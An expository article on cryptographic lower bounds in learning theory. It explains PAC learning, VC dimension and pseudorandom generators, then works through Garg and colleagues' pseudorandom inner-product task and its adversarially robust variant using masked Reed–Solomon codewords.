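# Cryptographic hardness of learning: why efficient learners can need far more parameters than unbounded ones

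## What it means to learn a rule, and three prices of limited computing time

Computational learning theory is the study of what machines can learn from examples, how many examples they need and how long they must compute. In the standard setting, a fixed rule sorts objects into two kinds, such as spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm receives objects with their correct labels and must produce a program that labels new objects well. One line of work in the field uses tools from cryptography. Anyone who holds the key to a good cipher can run it quickly, but its output looks like noise to everyone else, however much of it they collect. If the cipher serves as the rule and its output as the labels, the rule is short to describe and quick to compute, but no fast algorithm can recover it from examples.

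Whether the data determine the rule is thus a separate question from whether anyone can work it out in a reasonable time. An *unbounded learner* is limited only by the data it sees and may compute for as long as it likes. An *efficient learner* must finish in polynomial time, which means its running time may grow as a fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n⁵, but not exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Comparing the two on the same task measures the effect of the time limit. This effect is of interest partly because modern neural networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) asked whether the need for such large models could come at least partly from the learner's limited computing time.

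### Valiant's model

The field builds on the definition of learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which counts a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) sets out the version now in general use. Objects are usually strings of n bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the object. A rule f gives every string the label 0 or 1. The learner does not know f, but it knows a *concept class* C, a set of rules that contains f. The learner receives objects x drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D, each with its label f(x). It then outputs a model h. The *error* of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new object drawn from D.

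An algorithm learns the class C if, for every rule f in C, every distribution D and every choice of two tolerances ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a model whose error is at most ε. This is called probably (δ) approximately (ε) correct, or PAC, learning. The learner needs ε because some objects may be too rare to appear in any reasonable sample, and δ because an unlucky draw may produce an unrepresentative sample. Valiant's original version differed in some details (the learned program could err only by missing positive cases, and the learner could sometimes query an oracle), but it already included the two tolerances and required polynomial running time.

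A *proper* learner must output a rule from C. An *improper* learner may output any model that runs fast. Without the speed condition, a learner could count as efficient by outputting the raw data with an instruction to search for a matching rule for each prediction. Under Servedio's convention, a learner runs in time t only if its models also make each prediction within time t.

### Why parameters are counted in bits

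Garg and colleagues measure a model's size in bits rather than by counting its adjustable numbers, because a single number with unlimited digits could hold an entire data set. A learner outputs models with at most p bits of parameters if it outputs at most 2^p different models over all the data sets it could receive. Given a numbered list of those models, p bits are enough to identify the one the learner chose. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has at most 16 million bits of parameters in this sense.

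The count leaves out anything that doesn't depend on the data, such as the code that runs the network. It measures how much the learner carried over from its examples into the model. The *parameter gap* of a task is the difference in size between the smallest model an unbounded learner can output and the smallest an efficient learner can output. The *sample gap* is the difference in the number of examples the two learners need.

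### How many examples are enough

Suppose that C is finite and that the learner outputs some rule in C that agrees with every example it has seen. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since C contains at most |C| bad rules, the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |C| · e^(−εm). This falls to δ when

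m = (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. That many examples are enough, whatever the distribution.

For a class of 2^128 rules, one for each value of a 128-bit key, with ε = δ = 0.01, ln|C| is about 88.7 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the formula gives 100 × 93.3, or about 9,300 examples. That many labelled examples suffice to find, with 99% confidence, a rule that is 99% accurate, even though the class has more than 10^38 members. Doubling the size of the class adds only about 69 examples, because the formula depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to name a rule.

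This calculation leaves out the time it takes to find the agreeing rule. A computer that tested a billion billion rules a second would need about eleven trillion years to go through all 2^128. Some classes have a shortcut. Suppose each rule is a *parity*, which adds up some unknown subset of 128 input bits and outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. There are again exactly 2^128 rules, but each example is a linear equation in 128 unknowns, and the schoolbook method of eliminating unknowns one by one solves the whole system almost at once. Two classes of the same size can therefore need enormously different amounts of computing time, even though the formula gives the same number of examples for both.

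For infinite classes ln|C| is infinite, so theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, suppose each rule in a class labels the numbers inside one interval 1 and all other numbers 0. These rules shatter any two points but no three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. A finite class has VC dimension at most log₂|C|, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d rules.

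In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that, for a class of VC dimension d, any learner that outputs a rule from the class agreeing with its examples succeeds with max((4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)) examples. For intervals, with 1% error and 1% risk of failure (ε = δ = 0.01), that is about 16,600 examples. The VC dimension also determines, up to constant factors, how many examples any learner needs. An unbounded learner can therefore learn even the class of all circuits of polynomial size from polynomially many examples. Blumer and colleagues also showed that efficient proper learning is possible if and only if the VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and a polynomial-time randomised algorithm can find a rule in the class that agrees with the data.

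### A 475-bit rule and a 1.3-million-bit model

That second condition can fail even for short rules. Suppose each email is described by 100 yes-or-no features, and an email is spam if it meets every condition on at least one of three lists. This rule is a three-term DNF (*disjunctive normal form*) formula, which is three ANDs joined by ORs. Each list is one term, in which a variable can appear plain, negated or not at all, so there are 3^100 possible terms and at most 3^300 formulas. Specifying one formula therefore takes at most log₂(3^300), or about 475 bits. By the finite-class bound, an unbounded learner needs at most about 33,400 examples at ε = δ = 0.01.

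Learning efficiently becomes hard if the learner has to output its answer in the same form. Pitt and Valiant showed this in 1988 in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, and the case of three terms has a short proof. It starts from the puzzle of colouring every point in a network of points and lines with one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This puzzle is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP.

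The proof turns a network of n points into labelled strings of n bits. Each point i becomes a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else. Each line between points i and j becomes a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else. Suppose the network has a valid colouring in red, green and blue. The red term is the AND of all variables whose points are not red, and the green and blue terms are built the same way. The positive example for a red point satisfies the red term, because its only 0 is in a variable that the term leaves out. The negative example for a line could satisfy the red term only if both ends of the line were red, which a valid colouring does not allow. The same reasoning applies to green and blue, so the OR of the three terms fits all the examples.

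Now suppose that some three-term formula fits all the examples. Every positive example satisfies at least one term, so colour its point by one such term. If a line joined points i and j of the same colour, a single term would accept both of their positive examples. Variables i and j are each 0 in one of those examples and 1 in the other, so the term cannot mention either variable. It would then also accept the negative example for the line, which contradicts the fit. A valid colouring therefore exists exactly when a fitting formula does.

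We can use a proper learner to solve the puzzle by giving it random draws from this finite set of examples and setting ε so small that a single mistake on the set would exceed the permitted error. If the network has a colouring, the learner will probably return a formula that fits, and anyone can check that it does. A fast proper learner would thus yield a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists think impossible. Pitt and Valiant showed that, for k of at least 4, an efficient learner cannot learn k-term formulas even if it may output formulas of 2k − 3 terms, and Servedio reports later work that extends the obstacle to any constant number of terms.

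Efficient learners can still learn the class by outputting a different kind of formula. The formula (a AND b) OR (c AND d) means the same as (a OR c) AND (a OR d) AND (b OR c) AND (b OR d). Any three-term DNF formula can similarly be rewritten as an AND of *clauses*, each an OR of at most three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Pitt and Valiant, who credit this observation to R. Boppana, combined it with an algorithm from Valiant's 1984 paper. The learner starts with a list of every clause of up to three literals. For each positive example, it deletes every clause that the example makes false. It never deletes a clause of the true rule, because positive examples satisfy all of those. Its final model labels an email as spam if the email satisfies every remaining clause. The model never labels legitimate mail as spam, so its only mistakes are spam that it lets through.

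Over 100 variables there are 1,313,600 such clauses. The model uses one bit for each to record whether it survived, so it takes about 1.3 million bits, some 2,760 times the length of the rule that generated the data. The ratio grows with the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, the formula takes about 4,750 bits and the list over 1.3 billion. Using the list also raises the number of examples that the finite-class bound guarantees to be enough, from about 33,400 to about 91 million for 100 variables. In return, the learner does roughly 10^14 clause checks, a manageable number, whereas a search through the formulas would have some 10^143 candidates.

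Nobody has proved a parameter gap here. The colouring argument concerns only learners that answer in a particular form, and an efficient learner with another kind of model might need far fewer than 1.3 million bits. Servedio notes that for a constant number of terms k, nobody has improved on the clause method's running time of n^O(k) in four decades. He adds that a learner whose running time is polynomial in both n and k remains conceivable. Nor has anyone proved that every efficient learner needs the extra examples. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) point out in *Computational Sample Complexity* that the sample gap for these formulas is between the unbounded learner and known efficient algorithms.

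### What one has to assume

To prove a gap, one must rule out every efficient learner, whatever form its models take. Any such proof must assume that computers cannot do certain things quickly. Suppose that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, equaled NP, so that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly. It is easy to check whether a short rule agrees with a given set of examples, so finding one would be easy too. As Pitt and Valiant pointed out, a learner could then draw as many examples as the sample bound requires and use the fast method to find an agreeing rule in the class, which would make most reasonable classes learnable. The 475-bit spam rule could be found this way. A proof of a gap on such classes would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is why, as Servedio explains, hardness results in this field assume something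 at least that strong.

P ≠ NP is not known to be enough to rule out efficient learners of every form. It means only that every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, and those inputs might be rare. Theorists therefore look to cryptography for problems that are hard on typical inputs, in particular inverting a *one-way function*. Such a function f can be computed in polynomial time but is hard to invert. Suppose an algorithm receives f(x) for a random λ-bit input x, and succeeds if it outputs any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). The function is one-way if every polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with only *negligible* probability, meaning a probability that falls below 1/λ^c for every fixed power c once λ is large enough. The length λ is called the *security parameter*. A probability of 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not, because λ^10 attempts, still a polynomial number,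 would give a good chance of success. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate, since recovering the primes from their product appears to be hard. If P = NP, no one-way functions exist.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast function g that stretches a random seed s of λ bits into a longer string of α bits that passes for random. Precisely, for every randomised polynomial-time test A that outputs 0 or 1, the quantity

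|Pr[A(g(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(y) = 1]|

is negligible, where y is a truly random string of α bits. An observer with unlimited time could easily tell the two apart by listing all 2^λ possible outputs and looking for the string on the list, where a truly random string appears with probability at most 2^(λ−α). The disguise works only against observers who are short of time.

*A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A generator that adds a single bit is enough to build one that adds many. Each round runs the generator on a λ-bit seed, sets aside one of the resulting λ + 1 bits, and uses the other λ as the next seed. After k rounds there are λ + k bits. The proof that this longer string is still pseudorandom uses a chain of k + 1 strings, from fully generated to fully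 random, in which each string replaces one more round of the generator with true randomness. An efficient test that told the two ends apart with advantage a would tell some pair of neighbours apart with advantage at least a/k. If a is non-negligible and k is polynomial in λ, then a/k is also non-negligible, and since neighbours differ in a single round, the test would break the original generator. One-way functions therefore give generators whose output is longer than the seed by any polynomial factor, say λ^10 bits from λ. The seed is a short description of the output, but an efficient algorithm given only the output cannot recover the seed.

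### Three prices

If one-way functions exist, theorists can prove that a time limit restricts a learner in three ways. The first is that an efficient learner cannot learn some classes of rules, no matter how many examples it sees or how large a model it may output. Valiant observed in 1984 that if a cipher is secure against an attacker who chooses the messages, no efficient learner can approximate the function it computes.

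On other classes, an efficient learner succeeds but needs more data. Decatur and colleagues constructed classes on which an efficient learner needs more examples than an unbounded learner by nearly any chosen polynomial factor.

The third consequence of limited computing time is a larger model. Larger models often require more data too, because each additional bit in a model adds about 69 examples to the finite-class bound at 1% error. But model size is a separate burden, since a larger model takes more storage and more computation for every prediction. Garg and colleagues proved that this larger size can be unavoidable. For a rule built from a pseudorandom string, an unbounded learner can output the seed, while every efficient learner must output a model about as long as the string.

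## A pseudorandom inner product: a short model exists, but an efficient learner must output a long one

Garg and colleagues wanted a task that an efficient learner can master, but only with a large model. Tasks that it cannot master at all do not serve this purpose, because saying that the learner needs infinitely many parameters for them only means that it fails. They therefore started from the parity rule, which Gaussian elimination learns quickly, and changed where its secret comes from.

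Let P be a string of α bits, and let each input x be a uniformly random string of the same length. The label of x is the inner product of x and P modulo 2,

⟨x, P⟩ = x₁P₁ + x₂P₂ + … + x_αP_α (mod 2),

which is 1 if x and P both have a 1 at an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. If P is itself random, the rule has no description much shorter than α bits, and the two kinds of learner are in the same position: both need a model about as long as P. Garg and colleagues instead set P = f(s), where f is a pseudorandom generator and s is a random seed of λ bits. The learner knows f but not s. There are now at most 2^λ possible rules instead of 2^α, so every one of them has a description of λ bits.

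### A generator small enough to write out

Take λ = 2 and α = 6, with the following generator.

| Seed s | P = f(s) |
|---|---|
| 00 | 010110 |
| 01 | 101011 |
| 10 | 110100 |
| 11 | 001101 |

Suppose the secret seed is 10, so that P = 110100. The input 100000 has label 1 because it picks out the first bit of P, and 010000 has label 1 because it picks out the second. These two examples are enough for a learner that searches through the seeds. Only one of the four strings begins with 11, so the seed must be 10, and the learner outputs 10 as its model. To label 000111, the model expands 10 into 110100, adds the last three bits and outputs 1.

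Gaussian elimination, the standard method for learning parities, does not use the generator. After the same two examples it has P₁ = 1 and P₂ = 1, and 16 strings still fit, of which eight give 000111 the label 1 and eight give it the label 0. The method needs six independent examples, none of which is a sum of others. An example can involve more than one bit. If the second example had been 110000 with label 0, adding its equation to the first would also have given P₂ = 1. At the end the learner stores all six bits.

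Nothing is hard in this toy case, since anyone can try four seeds. For 128-bit seeds the table would have 2^128 rows.

### What each learner achieves at full size

Let λ = 128 and α = 128² = 16,384. The unbounded learner goes through all the seeds and keeps one that agrees with every example. Two different strings P and P′ give different labels on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong string agrees with m random examples with probability 2^(−m). With 2^128 seeds and 135 examples, the chance that any wrong string agrees with all of them is below 2^(−7), or less than 1%. The finite-class bound gave 9,300 examples for a class of this size, but far fewer are enough here because every wrong string mislabels half of all inputs. The learner's model is the 128-bit seed.

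The efficient learner finds P by solving linear equations. The same argument, applied to all 2^16,384 strings, shows that 16,391 random examples determine P with probability above 99%. Gaussian elimination then takes roughly 4 × 10^12 single-bit operations, perhaps a minute on one ordinary processor. The learner's model is P itself, which at 16,384 bits (two kilobytes) is 128 times as long as the seed. Since a generator can stretch its seed by any polynomial factor, the ratio of model length to seed length can be any fixed power of λ. It cannot grow faster than polynomially, because an efficient learner has only polynomial time to write down its model.

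The theorem is that the efficient learner cannot do much better. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner whose models have at most α/2 bits can bring its expected error below 1/3, where the expectation runs over the random training examples and the learner's own random choices. (The paper's formal task includes a second pseudorandom string, of β bits, which matters only when an attacker tampers with the inputs. Its upper bounds are therefore 2λ bits of parameters and on the order of λ/ε examples for the unbounded learner, and α + β bits and on the order of (α + β)/ε examples for the efficient one.)

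### Replacing the pseudorandom string by a random one

Suppose an efficient learner L outputs models of at most α/2 bits and has expected error below 1/3 for every seed. Then the following procedure tests whether a string y of α bits came from the generator.

1. Draw as many random inputs as L needs, and label each input x with ⟨x, y⟩.
2. Run L on these examples to obtain a model h.
3. Draw one more random input x. Output 1 if h(x) = ⟨x, y⟩, and 0 otherwise.

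If y = f(s) for a random seed s, the procedure outputs 1 with probability above 2/3, because L errs with probability below 1/3. (The paper gives this probability as the learner's error instead of one minus the error, but the mistake does not affect the argument.) If y is truly random, every learner with models this short errs with probability above 3/8, as the second half of the proof shows, so the procedure outputs 1 with probability below 5/8. The two probabilities differ by more than 2/3 − 5/8 = 1/24. Every step runs in polynomial time, so the procedure efficiently distinguishes the generator's output from random strings by a constant margin. No such test exists for a pseudorandom generator, so L cannot exist.

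The gap between 3/8 and 1/3 absorbs the negligible difference that even a good generator allows. Both numbers are lower than they need to be. Averaged over the seeds, an efficient learner with a short model has error within a negligible distance of 1/2, which is the error of random guessing.

The test has y, so it can answer any query L makes. The argument therefore holds unchanged even if L chooses its own inputs or reads y directly. This means the theorem also covers learners with much more information than usual.

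### How much a short model leaves open

In the second half of the proof, P is random and computing time no longer matters. The argument is that α/2 bits cannot hold enough information about α random bits.

A learner could leave out some of P. If it stores every bit but one and assumes the missing bit is 0, it is right half the time. When it is wrong, the model mislabels every input with a 1 in that position, which is half of them, so the average error is 25%. With k bits missing, the assumption is entirely right with probability 2^(−k), and otherwise the model errs on exactly half of the inputs. The average error is then (1 − 2^(−k))/2, which is 37.5% for two missing bits and 49.95% for ten, barely better than guessing.

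A cleverer learner might not store bits of P at all but some summary of them, so the proof needs a measure of what any model leaves open. The *min-entropy* of a random quantity X is

H∞(X) = −log₂ max_w Pr[X = w].

If the most likely value of X has probability 2^(−k), X has k bits of min-entropy, and the best single guess at X succeeds with probability 2^(−k). The more familiar Shannon entropy is an average. For example, a 16-bit string that is all zeros half the time and uniformly random otherwise has about 9 bits of Shannon entropy but only about 1 bit of min-entropy, because the guess "all zeros" is right half the time. The proof has to hold against the best possible guess, so it uses min-entropy.

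A random P has min-entropy α. Suppose someone tries to guess P from the learner's model, which has at most p bits. Each possible model leads to one guess, so there are at most 2^p guesses, and a random P is among them with probability at most 2^(p−α). Measured by this guessing probability, P keeps at least α − p bits of min-entropy on average, which is α/2 bits when p = α/2.

Some models may be much more informative than average, but they must be rare. If the learner output models that allow a correct guess with probability at least 2^(−α/4) more than a 2^(−α/4) fraction of the time, the average guessing probability would exceed 2^(−α/2). So, except with probability at most 2^(−α/4), the learner outputs a model that leaves P with more than α/4 bits of min-entropy, which is 4,096 bits for α = 16,384.

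A string can be hard to guess as a whole and still have some predictable bits, so the proof needs the inner product to show that the label, a single bit, is unpredictable. Suppose a model leaves P with k bits of min-entropy. For a given input x, let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the label is 0 and 1, given the remaining uncertainty about P. The best prediction is right with probability 1/2 + |p₀ − p₁|/2, so the proof must bound |p₀ − p₁| for a typical x.

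Draw two strings P′ and P″ independently from the remaining possibilities. The probability that they give x the same label, minus the probability that they give it different labels, is p₀² + p₁² − 2p₀p₁ = (p₀ − p₁)². Now average over all inputs x. If P′ and P″ differ, they agree on exactly half of the inputs and disagree on the other half, which contributes zero. If they are equal, they always agree, which contributes one. The average of (p₀ − p₁)² is therefore the probability that P′ = P″, and this is at most 2^(−k). Since the average of a quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square, the best predictor is right with probability at most

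1/2 + ½ · 2^(−k/2).

With k = 4,096, the advantage over a coin flip is at most 2^(−2049). Theorists say the inner product *extracts* a nearly perfect random bit from a string that is only hard to guess. Garg and colleagues cite this as a special case of the leftover hash lemma of Håstad and colleagues.

For random P, the expected error is therefore at least (1 − 2^(−α/4)) times a number negligibly below 1/2. This is well above 3/8, which completes the proof. The second half of the proof also holds for learners with unlimited time, so it gives no gap by itself. The gap comes from the first half, because an efficient learner has to treat P as a random string, while an unbounded one can find the seed.

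### Long models for short inputs

So far an input has as many bits as P. A model as long as its input is nothing remarkable, since any linear rule stores one coefficient for each input bit. Garg and colleagues regard this as a drawback and remove it with a *sampler*, a fixed function samp that turns a short random string u into a choice of n positions among the α positions of P. An input is now a pair (u, x), where x has n bits, and its label is

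⟨x, P|samp(u)⟩,

where P|samp(u) consists of the bits of P at the chosen positions. In the toy case with P = 110100, a string u that selects positions 1, 3 and 4 gives the bits 101, and the label of x = 110 is then 1·1 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 1.

The efficient learner can proceed as before. Each example is still a linear equation in the α bits of P, though it involves at most n of them. Elimination may leave some bits undetermined, but by the finite-class bound, any string that fits enough examples predicts well.

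Listing 256 positions out of 16,384 takes 256 × 14 = 3,584 bits, so if u were such a list, it would make up most of the input. A sampler can use a much shorter u because the positions it picks are not fully independent. Garg and colleagues take their sampler from Vadhan (2003), *On Constructing Locally Computable Extractors and Cryptosystems in the Bounded Storage Model*. It guarantees that if each position is assigned any number between 0 and 1, then for all but a small fraction of the strings u, the average over the sampled positions is not much lower than the average over all positions.

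This is enough to preserve min-entropy. Define the share of the i-th bit of a string w as log₂(1/q), where q is the probability of that bit given the bits before it. The shares of a string add up to log₂(1/Pr[X = w]), which is at least the min-entropy of X. If X has length α and min-entropy δα, every possible string therefore has an average share of at least δ per bit. The sampler picks positions whose average share is about as high, so the selected bits have nearly the same min-entropy per bit as the whole string. A very unlikely bit can have a share far above 1, outside the range that the guarantee covers, so Vadhan caps the shares and proves that this rarely loses much. Apart from a small statistical error, the sampled bits then have min-entropy at least δ − 3τ per bit, where τ can be chosen to be small. An earlier lemma by Nisan and Zuckerman lost a logarithmic factor.

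In the learning task, the short model leaves P with more than 1/4 of a bit of min-entropy per position, and the n sampled bits still have more than 1/5 of a bit each. By the extraction bound, the predictor's advantage is at most about 2^(−n/10). With n = 256, this is about one in a hundred million, not counting the sampler's own error. The length of u can be any small power of α. In the paper's example, the inputs have about λ^0.1 bits and α is λ^5.

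Short inputs make accuracy fall more gradually as a model is shortened. Suppose that n = 256 and that a model leaves out 64 of the 16,384 bits of a random P. An average input touches one missing bit, and the model errs on about 20% of inputs. If the model leaves out half of P, an average input touches 128 missing bits, and the model does no better than chance. With full-length inputs, a model only 200 bits shorter than P would do no better than chance.

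Vadhan's paper is about a cryptographic problem with the same structure. In the bounded storage model, which Ueli Maurer introduced in 1992, a source broadcasts a random string too long for the eavesdropper to store. Two parties with a short shared key sample a few of its bits and extract a secret from them. The eavesdropper has unlimited computing power, but what it stored leaves too much of the string undetermined. In the learning proof, the short model corresponds to the eavesdropper, which is why the second half of that proof, like security in the bounded storage model, needs no unproven assumption.

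### Why neither more data nor compression closes the gap

With 16,391 full-length examples, the efficient learner almost certainly has P. It can then compute the label of any input, so it could produce another million examples by itself. It lacks only the seed, and more labels do not make the seed easier to find.

The short model also runs in polynomial time. Given s, it rebuilds P = f(s) and takes the inner product. If f adds one bit per round, rebuilding P takes 16,256 rounds in the example above. A fixed program with 128 adjustable bits can therefore represent the rule exactly. Garg and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm, rather than what small models can represent, may be why families of small models that are expressive enough in theory, such as two-layer neural networks, reach lower accuracy than larger models. The theorem does not establish this, because it covers one constructed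 task and no particular kind of network.

Engineers often shrink neural networks after training, but no polynomial-time procedure can turn P into a model of at most α/2 bits that still predicts quickly and errs on fewer than a third of inputs. Running the learner and then such a procedure would itself be an efficient learner with short models, which the theorem rules out. This holds even if the procedure uses the code of f and the training data, and even if it gives up a good deal of accuracy within this error bound.

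Even deciding whether a short version exists is hard. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the links between learning and compression. One of its central problems is to decide whether some program of at most a given length prints a given string within a given number of steps. Every output of f has such a program, which consists of the seed and the code of f and is only a constant number of bits longer than λ. Almost no random string of α bits has one, because there are too few short programs. A fast method for deciding this would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. In the survey's terms, efficient learning depends on whether anyone can recognise or find short descriptions quickly, not merely on whether they exist.

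### Why prediction has to be fast

The theorem fails if only training has to be fast. In the toy case, a learner could run elimination, store only the first two bits of P, and search the four seeds at prediction time. At full size, the learner's code can contain a fixed list of 135 random strings of 16,384 bits. The learner finds P by elimination and stores only its inner products with these strings. To label an input, the model tries seeds until it finds one whose expansion gives the same 135 inner products. By the earlier calculation, that seed gives the right P with probability above 99%. Training takes polynomial time and the model stores only 135 bits, but a single prediction may require up to 2^128 trials.

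| Learner | Model | Size in bits | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | seed s | 128 | exponential | fast |
| Efficient | string P | 16,384 | fast | fast |
| Search postponed | 135 inner products | 135 | fast | exponential |

Garg and colleagues define a polynomial-time learner by its training time alone. Taken literally, that definition would include the learner in the last row, and the theorem would be false. Their proof also requires fast prediction, because the test that breaks the generator has to run the model on a new input.

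Servedio's convention rules out this learner because it limits prediction time as well as training time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, and Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *The computational complexity of learning*, set the same kind of limit. *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) shows that without a limit on prediction time, a limit on training time would have no effect, because every class that a slow algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples would count as learnable in polynomial time.

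### The assumption, and the authors' own limits

The gap on this task depends on one-way functions existing. If there were none, a fast algorithm could invert f on most seeds, at least for infinitely many values of λ, and the efficient learner could find P by elimination, run the inverter and output the seed. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The nearest recent advance is on an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which states that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix. Complexity theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it on 23 November 2026. Five days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math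 secrets*, still described P versus NP as a problem that AI might solve.

Garg and colleagues prove only that limited computing time can force models to be larger in some learning problems. They leave open whether this happens in real-world tasks, and say that most results separating two kinds of learner on a constructed task share this limitation. Their proof is for one-bit labels. It extends to any finite set of outputs, including real numbers of limited precision, but not to real numbers with infinitely many digits.

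"Overparameterization" in the paper's title means that the efficient learner's model is too large in comparison with the seed. In machine learning, the word often means that a model has more parameters than there are training examples, enough to memorise random labels. That is not the case here, because each label reveals at most one bit about P, so the learner needs a number of examples comparable to the length of its model.

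As of late 2026, it still appears to be unknown whether any natural task has a provable gap of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, cautions that a cryptographic lower bound on learning is only as strong as its assumption and the data distribution its construction produces. In the inner-product task, the inputs are uniformly random bits, but the rule is artificial. In recent work, Goldberg and colleagues observe that much of the general theory deals with very broad classes, such as all circuits of polynomial size, and that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

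*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) comes closer to the original question about large networks. It examines how a richer model can reduce the time or numerical precision that training needs to find a target, at some loss of statistical efficiency. It concludes that a predictor may be compact once learned and yet need a much richer representation during training. With the pseudorandom inner product, no efficient learner reaches the compact predictor, so its model must stay large even after training.

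## The same task under attack: how robustness changes the number of parameters

The pseudorandom inner product task assumes that a trained model receives every input intact, which often isn't guaranteed for deployed classifiers. A deliberate change to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*. Garg and colleagues asked whether a learner needs a larger model to withstand them, and how the answer depends on how much computing time the learner and the attacker each have.

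In their definition, the attacker receives an input, its correct label and the trained model, and may replace up to a fixed number of the input's symbols, where a symbol is a block of a few bits. The attacker succeeds if the model then gives a wrong label. A model's *robust error* is the probability that the attacker succeeds on a random input, and a *robust learner* produces models with small robust error. The attacker acts only after training, so the training examples are intact. An unbounded attacker finds a damaging change whenever one exists, while a polynomial-time attacker may miss it.

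The defence relies on *error-correcting codes*, which turn each message into a longer string, its codeword, so that the codewords of different messages differ in many places. If an attacker changes few enough symbols, the original codeword is still the nearest one, so a decoder can recover the message.

Garg and colleagues use the Reed–Solomon code, in which the k symbols of a message are the coefficients of a polynomial and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at n points. Two different polynomials with k coefficients agree on at most k − 1 points, so a decoder can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong symbols.

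### A masked copy of the message

The label of an input is again an inner product ⟨m, P⟩ of a random message m with a pseudorandom string P of α bits. The input now contains m twice, once in the clear and once as a codeword with a second pseudorandom string Q added to it:

(m, Enc(m) + Q).

Q has β bits, comes from its own secret seed and stays the same for every input.

A small example with numbers modulo 11 shows what Q does. The message (3, 5) stands for the polynomial 3 + 5x, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at x = 1, …, 8.

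| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Q | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The input consists of 3, 5 and the eight sums. If it arrives intact, a model can read the message from the first two numbers without using Q. Now suppose an attacker may change three symbols, and replaces 3, 5 with 9, 0 and the third sum, 7, with 2. A model that has stored Q subtracts it from the sums and gets 8, 2, 2, 1, 6, 0, 5, 10. Seven of these values lie on the line 3 + 5x. Any other line meets that one at most once, so it fits at most two of the values, and the model recovers (3, 5). A model that has no information about Q cannot recover the message, because for every possible message some mask would produce exactly these sums.

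Learning Q takes little time because m is visible in an intact training example, so the learner can encode m and subtract the result from the masked copy. As before, only an unbounded learner can then find the seeds, so an efficient one has to store both strings.

| Learner | Intact inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | λ bits are enough | 2λ bits are enough |
| Efficient | α bits are enough, α/2 are too few | α + β bits are enough, c·β/log λ are too few |

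Here c is a constant. The formal task again uses a sampler to keep the inputs short, and Q can be far longer than P, for instance β = λ^10 when α = λ^5.

### The attack, and a lost logarithm

If codewords have 256 symbols of 8 bits each and messages have 64 symbols, the attacker may change (256 − 64)/2 = 96 symbols.

1. Overwrite all 64 symbols of the clear message with random ones.
2. Choose 32 of the 256 positions of the masked codeword at random and overwrite those symbols too.

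The attack is fast and does not depend on the model. It works only if the message is less than a third as long as the codeword, since otherwise step 1 would use up the budget.

Step 1 alone would not be enough. Any 64 codeword symbols determine the message, so the label is a parity of some of their bits. Adding Q shifts this parity by a fixed bit, the parity of the corresponding bits of Q. A model that stored this bit could compute the label from the masked codeword. After step 2, the chance that all 64 symbols survive is about 1 in 20,000.

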